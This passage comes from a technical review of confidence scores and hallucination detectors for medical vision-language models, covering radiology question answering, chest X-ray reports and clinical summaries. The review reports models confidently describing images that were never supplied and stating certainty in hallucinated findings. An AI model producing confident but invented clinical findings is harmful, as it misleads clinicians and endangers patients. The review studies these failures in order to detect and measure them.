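Tests with HEDGE, a framework for comparing detectors, show how much the setup can change the results. Gautam and colleagues used it to test three models on all 451 VQA-RAD test questions and 500 questions about gastrointestinal endoscopy images from the KvasirVQA-x1 dataset. Qwen3-30B-A3B labelled the answers.

Errors were usually easiest to detect with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and hardest with MedGemma-4B. With a plain prompt on the endoscopy questions, the best VASE configuration reached 89.1% for Qwen2.5-VL, while no configuration exceeded 64% for MedGemma. The models' results were much closer on VQA-RAD.

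Gautam and colleagues link this order to how the models process images. Qwen2.5-VL keeps the image's proportions and uses more tokens for larger images. MedGemma stretches every image to a square and compresses it to 256 tokens, which could remove small details. LLaVA-Med, which usually ranked between the other two, crops the image to a small square. But the models also differ in their training data and language models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of image processing. A better test would vary the number of image tokens within a single model.

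The researchers also tried four prompts, which asked for a concise answer, a short clinical phrase, a minimal label or a single sentence. They describe the one-sentence prompt as the hardest for detection, and it was for Qwen2.5-VL on VQA-RAD, where semantic entropy scored 70.6% with that prompt and 75.5% to 77.6% with the others. But for LLaVA-Med, the one-sentence result of 74.0% was in the middle of the range.

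Minimal labels worked worst for MedGemma on the endoscopy questions, where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 52.2% with labels and 69.5% with clinical phrases. Changing the prompt can therefore shift the AUROC by more than the gap between the UniVRSE and CEBaG tests. Part of the effect may come from changes in the answers themselves, since a prompt can also change how often a model is right.

Semantic entropy's score can also depend on the text given to the clustering software. When the software grouped Qwen2.5-VL's short VQA-RAD labels by the similarity of their numerical representations, semantic entropy scored 77.8%. Adding the question to each label lowered the score to 65.1%, probably because the shared question made different answers look more alike. Adding the question made little difference when an entailment model grouped the labels.

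Taking more samples helped, but for Qwen2.5-VL on VQA-RAD, most of the improvement came by 10 to 15 samples, and going up to 30 usually added no more than 1 or 2 points.

### Overconfidence in eight open models

Byun and colleagues measured calibration as well as ranking on a combined set of questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019. In the table, a model's confidence in an answer is the share of 20 samples that agreed with it.

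| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 30.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 22.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 19.2 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 21.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 20.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 27.9 |

Every model was overconfident, with confidence exceeding accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points. This gap was not reliably smaller in larger models. Qwen3-VL became more accurate with size, but its confidence rose too. LLaVA-NeXT's gap was 7 points wider in its larger version than in its smaller one. These are general-purpose models with at most 38 billion parameters, so the results don't show what happens in much larger systems.

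Asking models to reason step by step made little difference to calibration, although they generated 20 to 50 times more text when sampling. Of the prompting changes, asking for several candidate answers with a confidence for each improved stated confidence the most, but the calibration error on open questions was still about 0.36. Platt scaling reduced this error to about 0.04 but left AUROC unchanged.

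Byun and colleagues combined each confidence score with VASE to improve the ranking. This raised AUROC by an average of 5.3 points across all eight models, and by 7.3 points on open questions. Most of the benefit came with only 10 to 25 labelled examples, and performance levelled off after 100 to 200.

Adding VASE produced the largest gain, 10.1 points, for stated confidence on open questions, partly because stated confidence started low. For InternVL3-8B, it raised the AUROC of stated confidence from 61.4% to 74.2%, but agreement among samples scored 76.4% without VASE. For Qwen3-VL-8B, VASE combined with stated confidence reached 77.1%, compared with 64.3% for agreement alone. Since VASE needs 20 samples anyway, a hospital should compare the combination with simple agreement before adopting it.

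VASE was less useful on yes/no questions, where it correlated only weakly with accuracy. The difference between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" worked better. Replacing VASE with this difference in the combined score raised AUROC by a further 15.0 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 6.3 points for InternVL3-8B. This fits the results for exam questions, since the whole answer is a single token in both cases.

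V-Loop also adds information that repeated sampling can miss. It turns an answer into a new question and checks whether the model's reply fits. For example, if the answer places a pneumothorax in the left upper lung, the new question is what abnormality is in the left upper lung. On open VQA-Med-2019 questions, adding this check to VASE raised AUROC from 70.9% to 73.5% for MedGemma-4B, from 68.0% to 76.0% for Lingshu-7B, and from 72.4% to 78.1% for InternVL3-8B. The check may still miss an invented finding if the model repeats it in its reply.

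### Ultrasound cases and newer commercial models

The strongest models in these tests were four commercial models that answered 94 multiple-choice cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked each model 20 times per case for an answer and how confident it was. They compared stated confidence, agreement among the 20 answers, and a combination of the two.

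The combined score multiplies an option's share of the answers by its average stated confidence, then takes the highest result. If a model chooses one option in 15 of 20 answers with an average confidence of 80%, that option scores 60%. The last three columns of the table give AUROCs.

| Model | Accuracy of majority answer | First stated confidence | Agreement | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
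| Gemini-3-Pro | 72% | 53.2% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 71.9% | 74.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | 55% | 70.6% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 59.7% | 57.7% | 62.9% |

The combined score was the best of the three for every model except Claude-4.5-Sonnet, for which the first stated confidence did better. But with only 94 cases, the 95% intervals extend about 9 to 12 points on either side of each value, so the combined score's 2.7-point lead over agreement for GPT-5 could easily be chance. Han and colleagues also devised the combined score after seeing these data, so it needs a test on new cases.

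For Gemini-3-Pro, agreement was clearly more useful than the first stated confidence. Averaging the stated confidence over the repeated answers raised Gemini-3-Pro's AUROC to 66.1% but lowered GPT-5's from 71.9% to 65.9%. This inconsistency suggests that chance affected at least some of the comparisons.

The combined score also improved calibration. For GPT-5, the expected calibration error was 0.098 with the combined score and 0.176 with the first stated confidence. Some of this improvement is automatic, because multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a number lower than either, which helps when a model is overconfident.

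Repeated sampling was slow. GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds to answer a case once and about 29 minutes to answer it 20 times. Han and colleagues found that about ten repetitions were enough for stable results. Running the repetitions in parallel would reduce the wait but not the cost.

### Stated confidence and length on chest X-rays

In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) tested six models on 856 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each image, they asked for a description, a yes/no answer about one finding and a list of possible diagnoses, along with a confidence from 0 to 100%. They counted both invented and missed findings as hallucinations.

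Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those contained hallucinations. A hospital could not use the confidence score to choose among these responses, since they all have the same score. The two percentages probably cover only responses from which software could extract a confidence score. If they covered all responses, Qwen2-VL's overall hallucination rate could be no higher than 76.5%, even if every response with lower confidence contained a hallucination, but Wang and Li report 82.3%.

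Among newer commercial models, expected calibration error was 0.725 for Qwen2-VL, 0.411 for GPT-5.1 and 0.113 for Gemini 3 Flash. Wang and Li do not report an AUROC for stated confidence.

Longer responses were more likely to contain hallucinations. Length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 78.2% across all models. A statistical model based on length reached 84.3%, and adding stated confidence, the type of request and the number of findings in the image raised this to only 85.8%.

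Much of answer length's apparent ability to detect errors comes from pooling different types of request. Lists of possible diagnoses were long and almost always contained an error by this definition, because they include diseases the patient does not have. Yes/no answers were short and more often correct. When each type was scored separately, length had an AUROC of 78.9% for lists of diagnoses, 64.5% for descriptions and 44.9% for yes/no answers. A detector tested on a similar mixture should therefore have to outperform length within each type of request, as well as in the pooled results.

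## Results for radiology reports and clinical summaries

A radiology report can mix correct and incorrect claims, whereas a short answer about an image is usually right or wrong as a whole. A single confidence score for a report averages over its claims and can hide an error. Suppose a detector gives nine of a report's claims a confidence of 0.95 and the tenth, an invented pneumothorax, 0.15. The report's average is 0.87. Another report with ten correct claims at 0.80 each averages 0.80, so the report with the dangerous error ranks as safer.

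Comparing whole reports has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated samples of a long text tend to look alike. Two reports that agree on nine normal findings and disagree only about a pneumothorax are 90% the same. Comparing smaller pieces avoids this problem, but software has to match the pieces first because the samples may order their claims differently or leave some out.

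### Scores for whole reports

VRO-GREEN measures a report's uncertainty by grading it against ten reports sampled for the same image. Wang and colleagues tested it on MIMIC-CXR with two report-writing models, RaDialog and a model released with the CheXpert Plus dataset. For RaDialog, the correlation between a report's uncertainty and its GREEN score against the radiologist's report was −0.53, so uncertainty accounts for about 28% of the variation in GREEN scores. For the other model, the correlation was −0.47.

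Withholding the most uncertain 20% of reports raised the average GREEN score by 10% for RaDialog and 9.2% for the other model. These gains are relative, so a 10% gain would raise an average of 0.30 to 0.33. If uncertainty and GREEN scores both roughly follow bell curves, the gain at a correlation of −0.53 is about half what a perfect ranking would achieve.

The score was almost useless for reports on patients with pneumothorax, a dangerous condition, where the correlation was only −0.08. Wang and colleagues think this is because only about 1% of the training cases had it.

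VRO-GREEN also helped reduce a common type of hallucination, references to earlier scans that don't exist. The researchers searched for 43 phrases typical of such references. As they withheld more of the uncertain reports, the share of remaining reports containing these phrases fell, while withholding reports at random made no difference.

RadFlag can also flag whole reports. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 208 images, flagging any report with at least two suspicious sentences. The 57 flagged MedVersa reports averaged 4.2 errors, compared with 1.9 for the other 151. For RaDialog, flagged reports averaged 3.6 errors and the others 2.7.

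Longer reports have more sentences to flag and more chances to be wrong, so these counts may overstate how well RadFlag works. A fairer comparison is the share of a report's medical terms that also appear in the radiologist's report. For MedVersa, this share was 28% in flagged reports and 41% in the rest, so RadFlag did find worse reports. For RaDialog, the shares were 30% and 31%, and the flagged reports covered slightly more of the radiologist's findings, so RadFlag may mostly have picked out longer reports.

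### GREEN in both the score and the label

In the main VRO-GREEN test, GREEN both computes the uncertainty and grades the report, so its mistakes can make uncertainty and report quality look more closely related than they are.

Wang and colleagues also calculated correlations with other quality metrics. The table compares VRO-GREEN with a much simpler uncertainty score based on how much the sampled reports overlap in wording. All figures are for RaDialog.

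| Metric used as the label | VRO-GREEN | Overlap in wording |
|---|---|---|
| GREEN | −0.53 | −0.39 |
| RadCliQ | −0.41 | −0.37 |
| BERTScore | −0.41 | −0.38 |
| RadGraph | −0.28 | −0.25 |
| BLEU | −0.12 | −0.12 |

The correlations with the other metrics may be weaker partly because those metrics measure quality less well. Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, had radiologists judge 970 generated reports against the images, ten for each of 97 examinations. A report was acceptable if it got every clinically relevant finding right. The researchers averaged the results for each examination and correlated them with the metrics. GREEN had a correlation of 0.70 with the radiologists' judgements, RadCliQ 0.48, BERTScore 0.47, RadGraph 0.37 and BLEU 0.27. The CheXbert score, which compares lists of conditions,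 had a correlation of −0.13.

VRO-GREEN correlates 37% more strongly than wording overlap with labels from GREEN, but only 7% to 12% more strongly with labels from RadCliQ, BERTScore or RadGraph. For the second report-writing model, the figures are 35% and 5% to 14%. Random errors in the metrics would not explain this gap, because they would weaken both scores' correlations by the same proportion. Much of VRO-GREEN's advantage over wording overlap may therefore come from using GREEN both to compute the uncertainty score and to supply the labels.

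Another explanation is that overlap in wording has an unfair advantage with the other metrics because they also depend partly on wording. Radiologists' grades for the same reports would settle the question. Grades based on the images would be best, because the radiologists in the study by Kontogeorgis and colleagues also judged 30 of the 97 original reports unacceptable.

### Scores for single sentences

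Wang and colleagues measured a sentence's uncertainty by how many of its RadGraph entities were missing from the samples. In 82.9% of RaDialog's reports, the most uncertain sentence was also the least accurate, but the most certain sentence was the most accurate in only 59.1%. The second model's results were almost the same, at 81.2% and 59.6%. The researchers conclude that their method misses hallucinations that the model repeats confidently.

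That is a serious limitation for a hospital that wants to know which sentences it can check less carefully. The accuracy labels here also come from RadGraph, so both percentages have the shared-metric problem.

Ties could also affect the percentages. Suppose four of a report's six sentences share no entities with the radiologist's report and the other two match it completely. If choosing any tied sentence counts as a success, a random choice would find a "least accurate" sentence 67% of the time and a "most accurate" one 33% of the time. A tester should compare both measured percentages with the success rate of random choices.

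RadFlag's sentence-level results show the same weakness among high-confidence sentences. Zhang and colleagues counted a sentence as an error if the radiologist's report did not fully support it, so a wrong size or side counted as much as an invented disease. Normal findings that the radiologist didn't mention counted as correct. The percentages below come from the published sentence counts.

| | MedVersa | RaDialog |
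|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 1,428 | 1,355 |
| Wrong, all sentences | 37% | 48% |
| Wrong, flagged sentences | 73% | 71% |
| Wrong, sentences not flagged | 31% | 43% |
| Share of all errors that RadFlag flagged | 28% | 24% |

More than 70% of the sentences that RadFlag flagged were wrong, so flagged sentences are well worth checking. But the sentences it did not flag were only slightly more likely to be correct than the average sentence. Deleting every flagged sentence had little effect on the quality of the reports, partly because it also removed some correct sentences.

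RadFlag worked best on sentences about medical devices and bones. For sentences about the lungs, the lining around them and the heart, it flagged about as many correct ones as wrong ones.

GPT-4 supplied both the support counts and the error labels, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the results. Three clinicians labelled 547 sentences as a check, and GPT-4's labels matched theirs on 84%.

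### A detector trained on hidden states

ReXTrust has the highest published AUROC among the report detectors discussed here. Hardy and colleagues tested it on findings from MedVersa's reports for the 58 held-out patients.

| Detector | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ReXTrust | 0.875 | 0.862 to 0.888 |
| RadFlag | 0.800 | 0.784 to 0.815 |
| Token entropy | 0.736 | 0.717 to 0.755 |

ReXTrust's AUROC was 0.896 on findings that GPT-4o classed as clinically important. Averaging its score with RadFlag's, with most of the weight on ReXTrust, raised the AUROC across all findings only slightly, to 0.882. If the researchers calculated the confidence intervals by resampling findings instead of patients, the intervals are probably too narrow.

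Hardy and colleagues defined errors as RadFlag did, but used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 to label them. When clinicians checked GPT-4's labels, 81% of the "wrong" labels and 86% of the "correct" labels were right. If GPT-4o's labels were no more accurate and its mistakes were random, even a perfect detector would appear to have an AUROC of only about 0.83.

ReXTrust scored higher than that, possibly because GPT-4o is a better labeller than GPT-4. But ReXTrust was also trained on GPT-4o's labels, so it may have learned some of GPT-4o's labelling mistakes and been scored as correct for repeating them. Clinicians would have to label findings from the test patients to determine which explanation is right.

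ReXTrust's accuracy also varied by type of finding. For several keywords, Hardy and colleagues took the quarter of findings with the highest risk scores and the quarter with the lowest, then measured how often ReXTrust classified them correctly. They report micro-averaged F1, which equals accuracy when there are two classes. It was 91% for pneumonia and 84% for pleural effusion, but 62% for pneumothorax, 60% for atelectasis and 58% for tubes.

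The low figure for pneumothorax doesn't necessarily mean that ReXTrust ranks these findings badly. Most reports correctly say there is no pneumothorax. If only 10% of such findings were wrong and the detector labelled the top quarter as hallucinated, its accuracy could not exceed 70%. But even with a good ranking, a hospital that treated every high score as an error would get many false alarms.

### Good rankings of mostly wrong claims

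Liao and colleagues tested UniVRSE on reports from three models and used ALFA to label the claims. The table gives AUROCs for three detectors. Its last two columns show UniVRSE's AUA (the average hallucinated share among the most confident claims) and the share that a random order would give. The random-order figures exclude extraneous claims, as the published AUA values seem to.

| Dataset and model | RadFlag | Semantic entropy | UniVRSE | UniVRSE's AUA | Random order |
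|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray, MedGemma-4B | 0.561 | 0.578 | 0.631 | 12% | 17% |
| IU-Xray, LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.697 | 0.757 | 0.781 | 89% | 96% |
| IU-Xray, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.737 | 0.804 | 0.817 | 17% | 38% |
| CheXpert Plus, MedGemma-4B | 0.565 | 0.568 | 0.590 | 45% | 50% |
| CheXpert Plus, LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.557 | 0.602 | 0.625 | 93% | 95% |
| CheXpert Plus, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.580 | 0.602 | 0.617 | 48% | 56% |

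UniVRSE had the highest AUROC of the three every time, with an average lead of 2.5 percentage points over semantic entropy.

Most of LLaVA-Med's highest-confidence claims on IU-Xray were hallucinated, even though the ranking was fairly good, because only 2.6% of all its claims matched the radiologists' reports. Even a perfect ranking would have an AUA of about 85%. No detector can make these reports safe to check lightly, because the model that writes them hallucinates so often.

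HuatuoGPT-Vision had a similar AUROC on the same dataset, but on average only 17% of its most confident claims were hallucinated. A hospital that compared only the AUROCs would find the two models almost equally suitable.

On CheXpert Plus, no detector did much better than guessing. With MedGemma, UniVRSE's AUA was 45%, barely below the 50% expected from a random order. RadFlag and semantic entropy had slightly lower AUAs, although UniVRSE had a higher AUROC than either.

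RadFlag's AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.74 in these tests, compared with 0.80 in the ReXTrust test. The models and datasets differ, but the labels may also explain part of the gap. The ReXTrust labels followed RadFlag's own rules, including the rule that an unstated normal finding counts as supported. ALFA has no such rule. It also doesn't count omissions, so none of these results shows whether a confident report is complete.

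### Training a model to state its confidence

Instead of adding a detector afterwards, developers can train the report-writing model to state a more accurate confidence. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, did this with MedGemma-4B. Their method, ConRad, was released in March 2026. The model writes a report and then a confidence from 0 to 10, and training gives it the reward

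$$R = \lambda\,\big[s \ln \hat p + (1 - s)\ln(1 - \hat p)\big]$$

where *p̂* is the stated confidence divided by 10, *s* is the report's GREEN score and λ is 100. If the GREEN score is 0.3, a confidence of 0.3 earns −61 and a confidence of 0.9 earns −164. The reward is highest when *p̂* equals *s*. The model doesn't know the GREEN score in advance, so it does best by stating the score it should expect on average.

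During training, the model writes several outputs for each image, and those with higher rewards become more likely. Training adjusts only the confidence tokens, to avoid changing how the model writes reports.

The table compares ConRad with other ways of scoring MedGemma's reports on MIMIC-CXR.

| Method | Expected calibration error | Correlation with GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.642 | 0.136 |
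| Stated confidence, trained on examples of GREEN scores | 0.206 | 0.160 |
| P(True) | 0.399 | 0.166 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.436 | 0.333 |
| Average token probability | 0.531 | 0.340 |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.121 | 0.372 |
| ConRad | 0.106 | 0.431 |

The calibration errors make ConRad's advantage look larger than it is. The reports' average GREEN score was about 0.25, so a model that stated a confidence of 0.25 after every report would have an error close to 0, even though its confidence would not distinguish better reports from worse ones. Average token probability and agreement among samples were not designed to be on the same scale as GREEN, and rescaling them would remove much of their error.

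Correlation is a better guide to how well each method ranks reports. ConRad had the strongest correlation, but its 95% interval (0.372 to 0.487) overlaps with that of the hidden-state classifier (0.318 to 0.422). A stated confidence of 7 is a prediction that the report will get a GREEN score of 0.7, not that it has a 70% chance of being correct.

GREEN is again both the target and the label, so the radiologists' check is important. Three raters scored every sentence in 50 reports. ConRad's confidence had a correlation of 0.27 with their average ratings, compared with 0.07 for the untrained model. With so few reports, the 95% interval for ConRad is wide, from about −0.01 to 0.51. ConRad's AUROC was 0.61 for predicting the reports in which most raters accepted each sentence.

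Asking a model to state its confidence also seems to make its reports slightly worse. MedGemma's average GREEN score was 0.283 when it wrote only the report, 0.257 when it was also prompted to state its confidence, and 0.252 after ConRad training.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a second version to state a confidence after each sentence. Here the label was whether the radiologist's report supported the sentence. Training raised AUROC from 0.558 to 0.633 and reduced calibration error from 0.438 to 0.239. The next table shows how accurate the sentences were at different confidence levels.

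| Sentences kept | Number | Supported by the radiologist's report |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,317 | 42.1% |
| Confidence 6 or higher | 4,634 | 47.1% |
| Confidence 8 or higher | 2,106 | 56.0% |
| Confidence 10 | 53 | 64.2% |

Accuracy rises with each step up in confidence, so the confidence scores help predict accuracy. The untrained model's scores predicted little. It gave 1,379 sentences a confidence of 10, and 44.7% of those were supported, compared with 42.5% of all its sentences.

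ConRad's highest-confidence group contains fewer than 1% of the sentences, and about a third of those were unsupported. Keeping only this group raised precision from 0.421 to 0.642 but lowered the GREEN score from 0.262 to 0.097, because the shortened reports left out many findings. Bani-Harouni and colleagues therefore recommend flagging uncertain sentences for review instead of deleting them.

The published average GREEN score of 0.097 probably excludes most of the reports. If the reports had about six sentences each, there were about 1,000 of them, and at most 53 could have kept any sentences. Empty reports score 0, so the average over all reports could not have been above about 0.05. The loss of content is therefore greater than the published score suggests.

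ConRad's calibration carried over to IU-Xray, a dataset it was not trained on. Its calibration error was 0.034, compared with 0.310 for the untrained model. These figures do not show whether the most confident reports on IU-Xray were also the most accurate.

### A developer's account of a newer system

Developers are starting to add confidence scores to larger radiology systems, but public evidence about them is limited. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, describe such a feature in a model from the company Harrison.ai, which is not cleared for clinical use. It combines three internal signals:

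- how widely the model spreads its attention over the text and image;
- how much the parts of the model that direct attention disagree;
- how unevenly the size of the hidden state changes from layer to layer.

The software measures all three signals at the last token of the answer. A long report therefore gets a single score that can't show which claims are doubtful. The software also corrects for tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, since these can make the model look more certain than it is.

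Mall and colleagues describe the confidence feature as "not yet tuned/calibrated" and illustrate it with a few examples instead of measuring its reliability. Corrected confidence was 0.79 to 0.82 for answers about a lung mass and a broken ankle, and 0.76 for a correct answer about Röntgen's 1895 X-ray of a hand. The developers take the lower score as a sign that the score responds to unfamiliar images.

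Another example used an artificial X-ray of an apple inside a chest. The model identified the apple as a breast implant and remained highly confident when challenged. The developers say the system has a separate check to reject such images. A few examples can't establish whether, for ordinary patients, an output with a confidence of 0.82 is safer to rely on than one with 0.76.

### Clinical summaries

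There is less evidence about confidence scores for clinical summaries than for radiology reports. The main result is ClinTrust's AUROC of 0.695 against physicians' labels.

Agreement among samples may be a poor sign of accuracy in summaries because every sample is based on the same document. If a record mentions a drug that the patient has stopped taking, a model might list it as a current drug in all ten summaries. The samples would agree completely, and semantic entropy would be 0 despite the error.

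Semantic entropy misses hallucinations when all of a model's responses to a question have the same meaning. Results from outside medicine suggest that this problem can be severe. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that it occurred in 39% of hallucinated cases on a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions and in 99% on a set of financial summaries. Semantic entropy could therefore detect almost none of the errors in the summaries.

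Among responses that all had the same meaning, a token-based uncertainty score was typically higher for hallucinations on six of the seven datasets. For clinical summaries, however, token log-probability was a weak detector in the ClinTrust study.

Averaging confidence across a whole summary could also hide one uncertain word, such as a dose or a date, among hundreds of predictable ones. Scoring each token separately might avoid this. *Reverse Probing* (2026) develops such a method for clinical text, but describes token-level faithfulness checking as an open problem.

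## Why confident medical text can be wrong

Confident errors in medical text have several causes, and a tester can check for each one separately.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Agreement among samples measures consistency and not truth, so sampling methods miss a mistake that the model repeats every time.

Yes/no questions make this problem worse because they have only two possible answers. If a model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.99, all ten samples will contain that answer about 90% of the time.

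In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) call such repeated errors "stable wrongness". They tested seven open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on yes/no questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.555. The method of Byun and colleagues, which adds VASE to a confidence score, reached only 0.586, even with the best of three versions chosen for each model and dataset. Among the 20% of answers that this method rated safest, the average risk score was 0.091 for wrong answers and 0.095 for correct ones, so the score did not distinguish between them within this group.

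A model can give the same answer each time a question is reworded and still be wrong. *PSF-Med* (2026) measures how often models change their answers when a question is paraphrased. MedGemma-27B rarely changed its answers, but 84% to 89% of its answers also stayed the same when a blank image replaced the real one. Some of its consistency may therefore come from patterns in the text rather than from the image.

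A tester can estimate how common repeated errors are by asking clinicians to check for errors in a sample of the outputs on which all the model's attempts agree. A hospital that filters outputs by agreement alone can't expect a lower error rate than the one in that group, even with the strictest cut-off.

### Answers that do not depend on the image

A vision-language model can often guess a plausible answer from the question alone. In the CEBaG tests, the log probabilities of answers with the real image were compared with those with a mildly disturbed image, and the correlations were 0.94 to 0.999. Asadi and colleagues also removed the image, and the correlation was still 0.96 to 0.98 for three of the four models and 0.78 for MedGemma-4B. These values may overstate how little the image matters. If they are based on whole answers, long answers will have low probabilities with or without an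 image, which raises the correlation.

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence because it tested missing images directly. The study, by a larger team that includes all the CEBaG developers, asked models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about images without supplying any. On average, the models described the missing images without expressing any doubt more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose missing scans and skin photographs, Gemini-3-Pro named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose.

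Four of these commercial models also kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual benchmark accuracy without images. Chance explains some of that, since a model that gets 70% of yes/no questions right with images would still get 50% right by guessing, or 71% of its usual accuracy. But chance can't explain why, in the same study, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the public questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, beat every commercial model tested and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on held-out questions.

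The *Mirage* results are about doubt expressed in words. Wu and colleagues measured numerical confidence, which they defined as the higher of the probabilities for "yes" and "no".

| Image supplied | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's image | 76.2% | 87.1% |
| None | 54.4% | 79.0% |
| Black image | 54.0% | 79.4% |
| Random image from the same dataset | 56.0% | 90.1% |

The models did use the images, since their accuracy fell almost to chance without the right one. Only about 60% of their answers stayed the same, and about half of yes/no answers would match by chance. The bigger problem is that their confidence scores barely fell when the image was missing and rose when it came from another patient.

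The effect can be even larger on mammograms. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma's confidence in its chosen answer rose from 57 with the real image to 95 with a blank image or no image.

One drawback of testing a model by removing the image is that the model may treat a missing image as a special case. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) replaced chest X-rays with a photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B usually replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". This reply is sensible, but it is little evidence of how the model answers when given an X-ray.

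Swapping in another patient's X-ray avoids this problem. Lotfinia and colleagues asked yes/no questions about findings and made two swaps for each question. The correct answer stayed the same for one new X-ray and reversed for the other. A model that reads the image well should keep its correct answers after the first swap and change them after the second.

| System | Correct answers kept, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
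|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 78% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74% | 48% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76% | 54% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86% | 15% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question. Mistral-Small changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when the correct answer changed. The other three models used the image, but after the opposite-label swap they kept about half of the answers that had been correct and were now wrong. Their confidence in correct answers was no higher when those answers depended on the region radiologists had marked than when they didn't.

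An answer that ignores the image can still be correct. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) found that only 2.5% of answers on SLAKE stayed exactly the same under three image replacements, and these were more accurate than the rest. In tests by Wu and colleagues, whether an answer stayed the same when the image was removed predicted errors barely better than chance (AUROC 0.538).

How far the probabilities move is more informative. For a chosen answer *a* and its opposite *b*, the shift is

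$$\Delta = \ln\frac{P_{\text{real}}(a)}{P_{\text{real}}(b)} - \ln\frac{P_{\text{altered}}(a)}{P_{\text{altered}}(b)}$$

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 with the real image. If a black image lowers the probability to 0.90, the shift in log-odds is 0.75. If the probability falls to 0.30 instead, the shift is 3.8, which means the real image contributed much more to the answer than in the first case.

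Wu and colleagues trained a detector on such shifts, using four altered inputs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.711. Adding other measures of the image's effect raised this to 0.736. Answers with strong support from the image tended to be right, which favours the reasoning behind VASE over CEBaG's, at least for yes/no questions. But the first term in the shift already measures confidence with the real image. The main comparison doesn't score that term separately, so it is unclear how much the altered images add.

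For reports, the test has to target individual statements. In *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) blur the part of the image a phrase seems to refer to, then have the model rewrite the report. Their detector, CLEAR, measures how much the phrase changes and how well it matches the image before and after blurring. On MIMIC-CXR reports generated by Lingshu-7B, CLEAR had an AUROC of 75.0%, compared with 65.2% for VASE and 40.7% for average token probability. For the other three models, CLEAR led VASE by 3 to 6 points.

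These results may be somewhat optimistic because two language models labeled the phrases, and Zou and colleagues dropped every phrase on which the two disagreed. These were probably harder to judge. The method also has trouble with true statements that a finding is absent, since "no effusion" may stay the same after blurring.

A tester who removes or swaps images should leave the prompt unchanged. In the *Mirage* study, GPT-5.1 did worse when told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so changing the prompt would hide part of the problem.

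### Rare conditions and other subgroups

A confidence score that works for most patients can fail for those with a particular disease. Wang and colleagues found that VRO-GREEN's correlation with GREEN scores for RaDialog's reports was −0.53 overall but close to zero for patients with pneumothorax.

| Patients | Correlation with GREEN |
|---|---|
| No finding | −0.68 |
| Fracture | −0.46 |
| Consolidation | −0.44 |
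| Pneumonia | −0.38 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | −0.34 |
| Pleural effusion | −0.28 |
| Pneumothorax | −0.08 |

The correlation was weaker than −0.53 in all 13 groups with a finding, including those not shown here, and stronger only in patients with no finding. The overall result may therefore come largely from normal X-rays and from the difference between normal and abnormal ones. The score would probably work less well in a hospital with sicker patients.

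The shortage of pneumothorax cases in training could explain the weak result. A model trained on few examples of a disease may write the same normal report in every sample, and VRO-GREEN will count that agreement as certainty. But rarity may not be the whole explanation, because fractures are also uncommon on chest X-rays and their correlation was −0.46. Chance could also contribute, since with 50 pneumothorax patients, for example, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.35 to 0.20.

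Common findings can have similar problems. Three of the four systems that Lotfinia and colleagues classed as using the image changed only 2% to 6% of their correct answers about atelectasis after the opposite-label swap. For pneumonia and consolidation, all four changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers.

For each important condition, testers should therefore report the number of patients, the ranking quality, and the accuracy of the most confident outputs. They should group patients by the findings in the reference, not those in the draft. If a draft misses a pneumothorax, grouping by the draft would put that patient among the normal cases and hide the most dangerous errors.

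### Familiar patterns that do not fit

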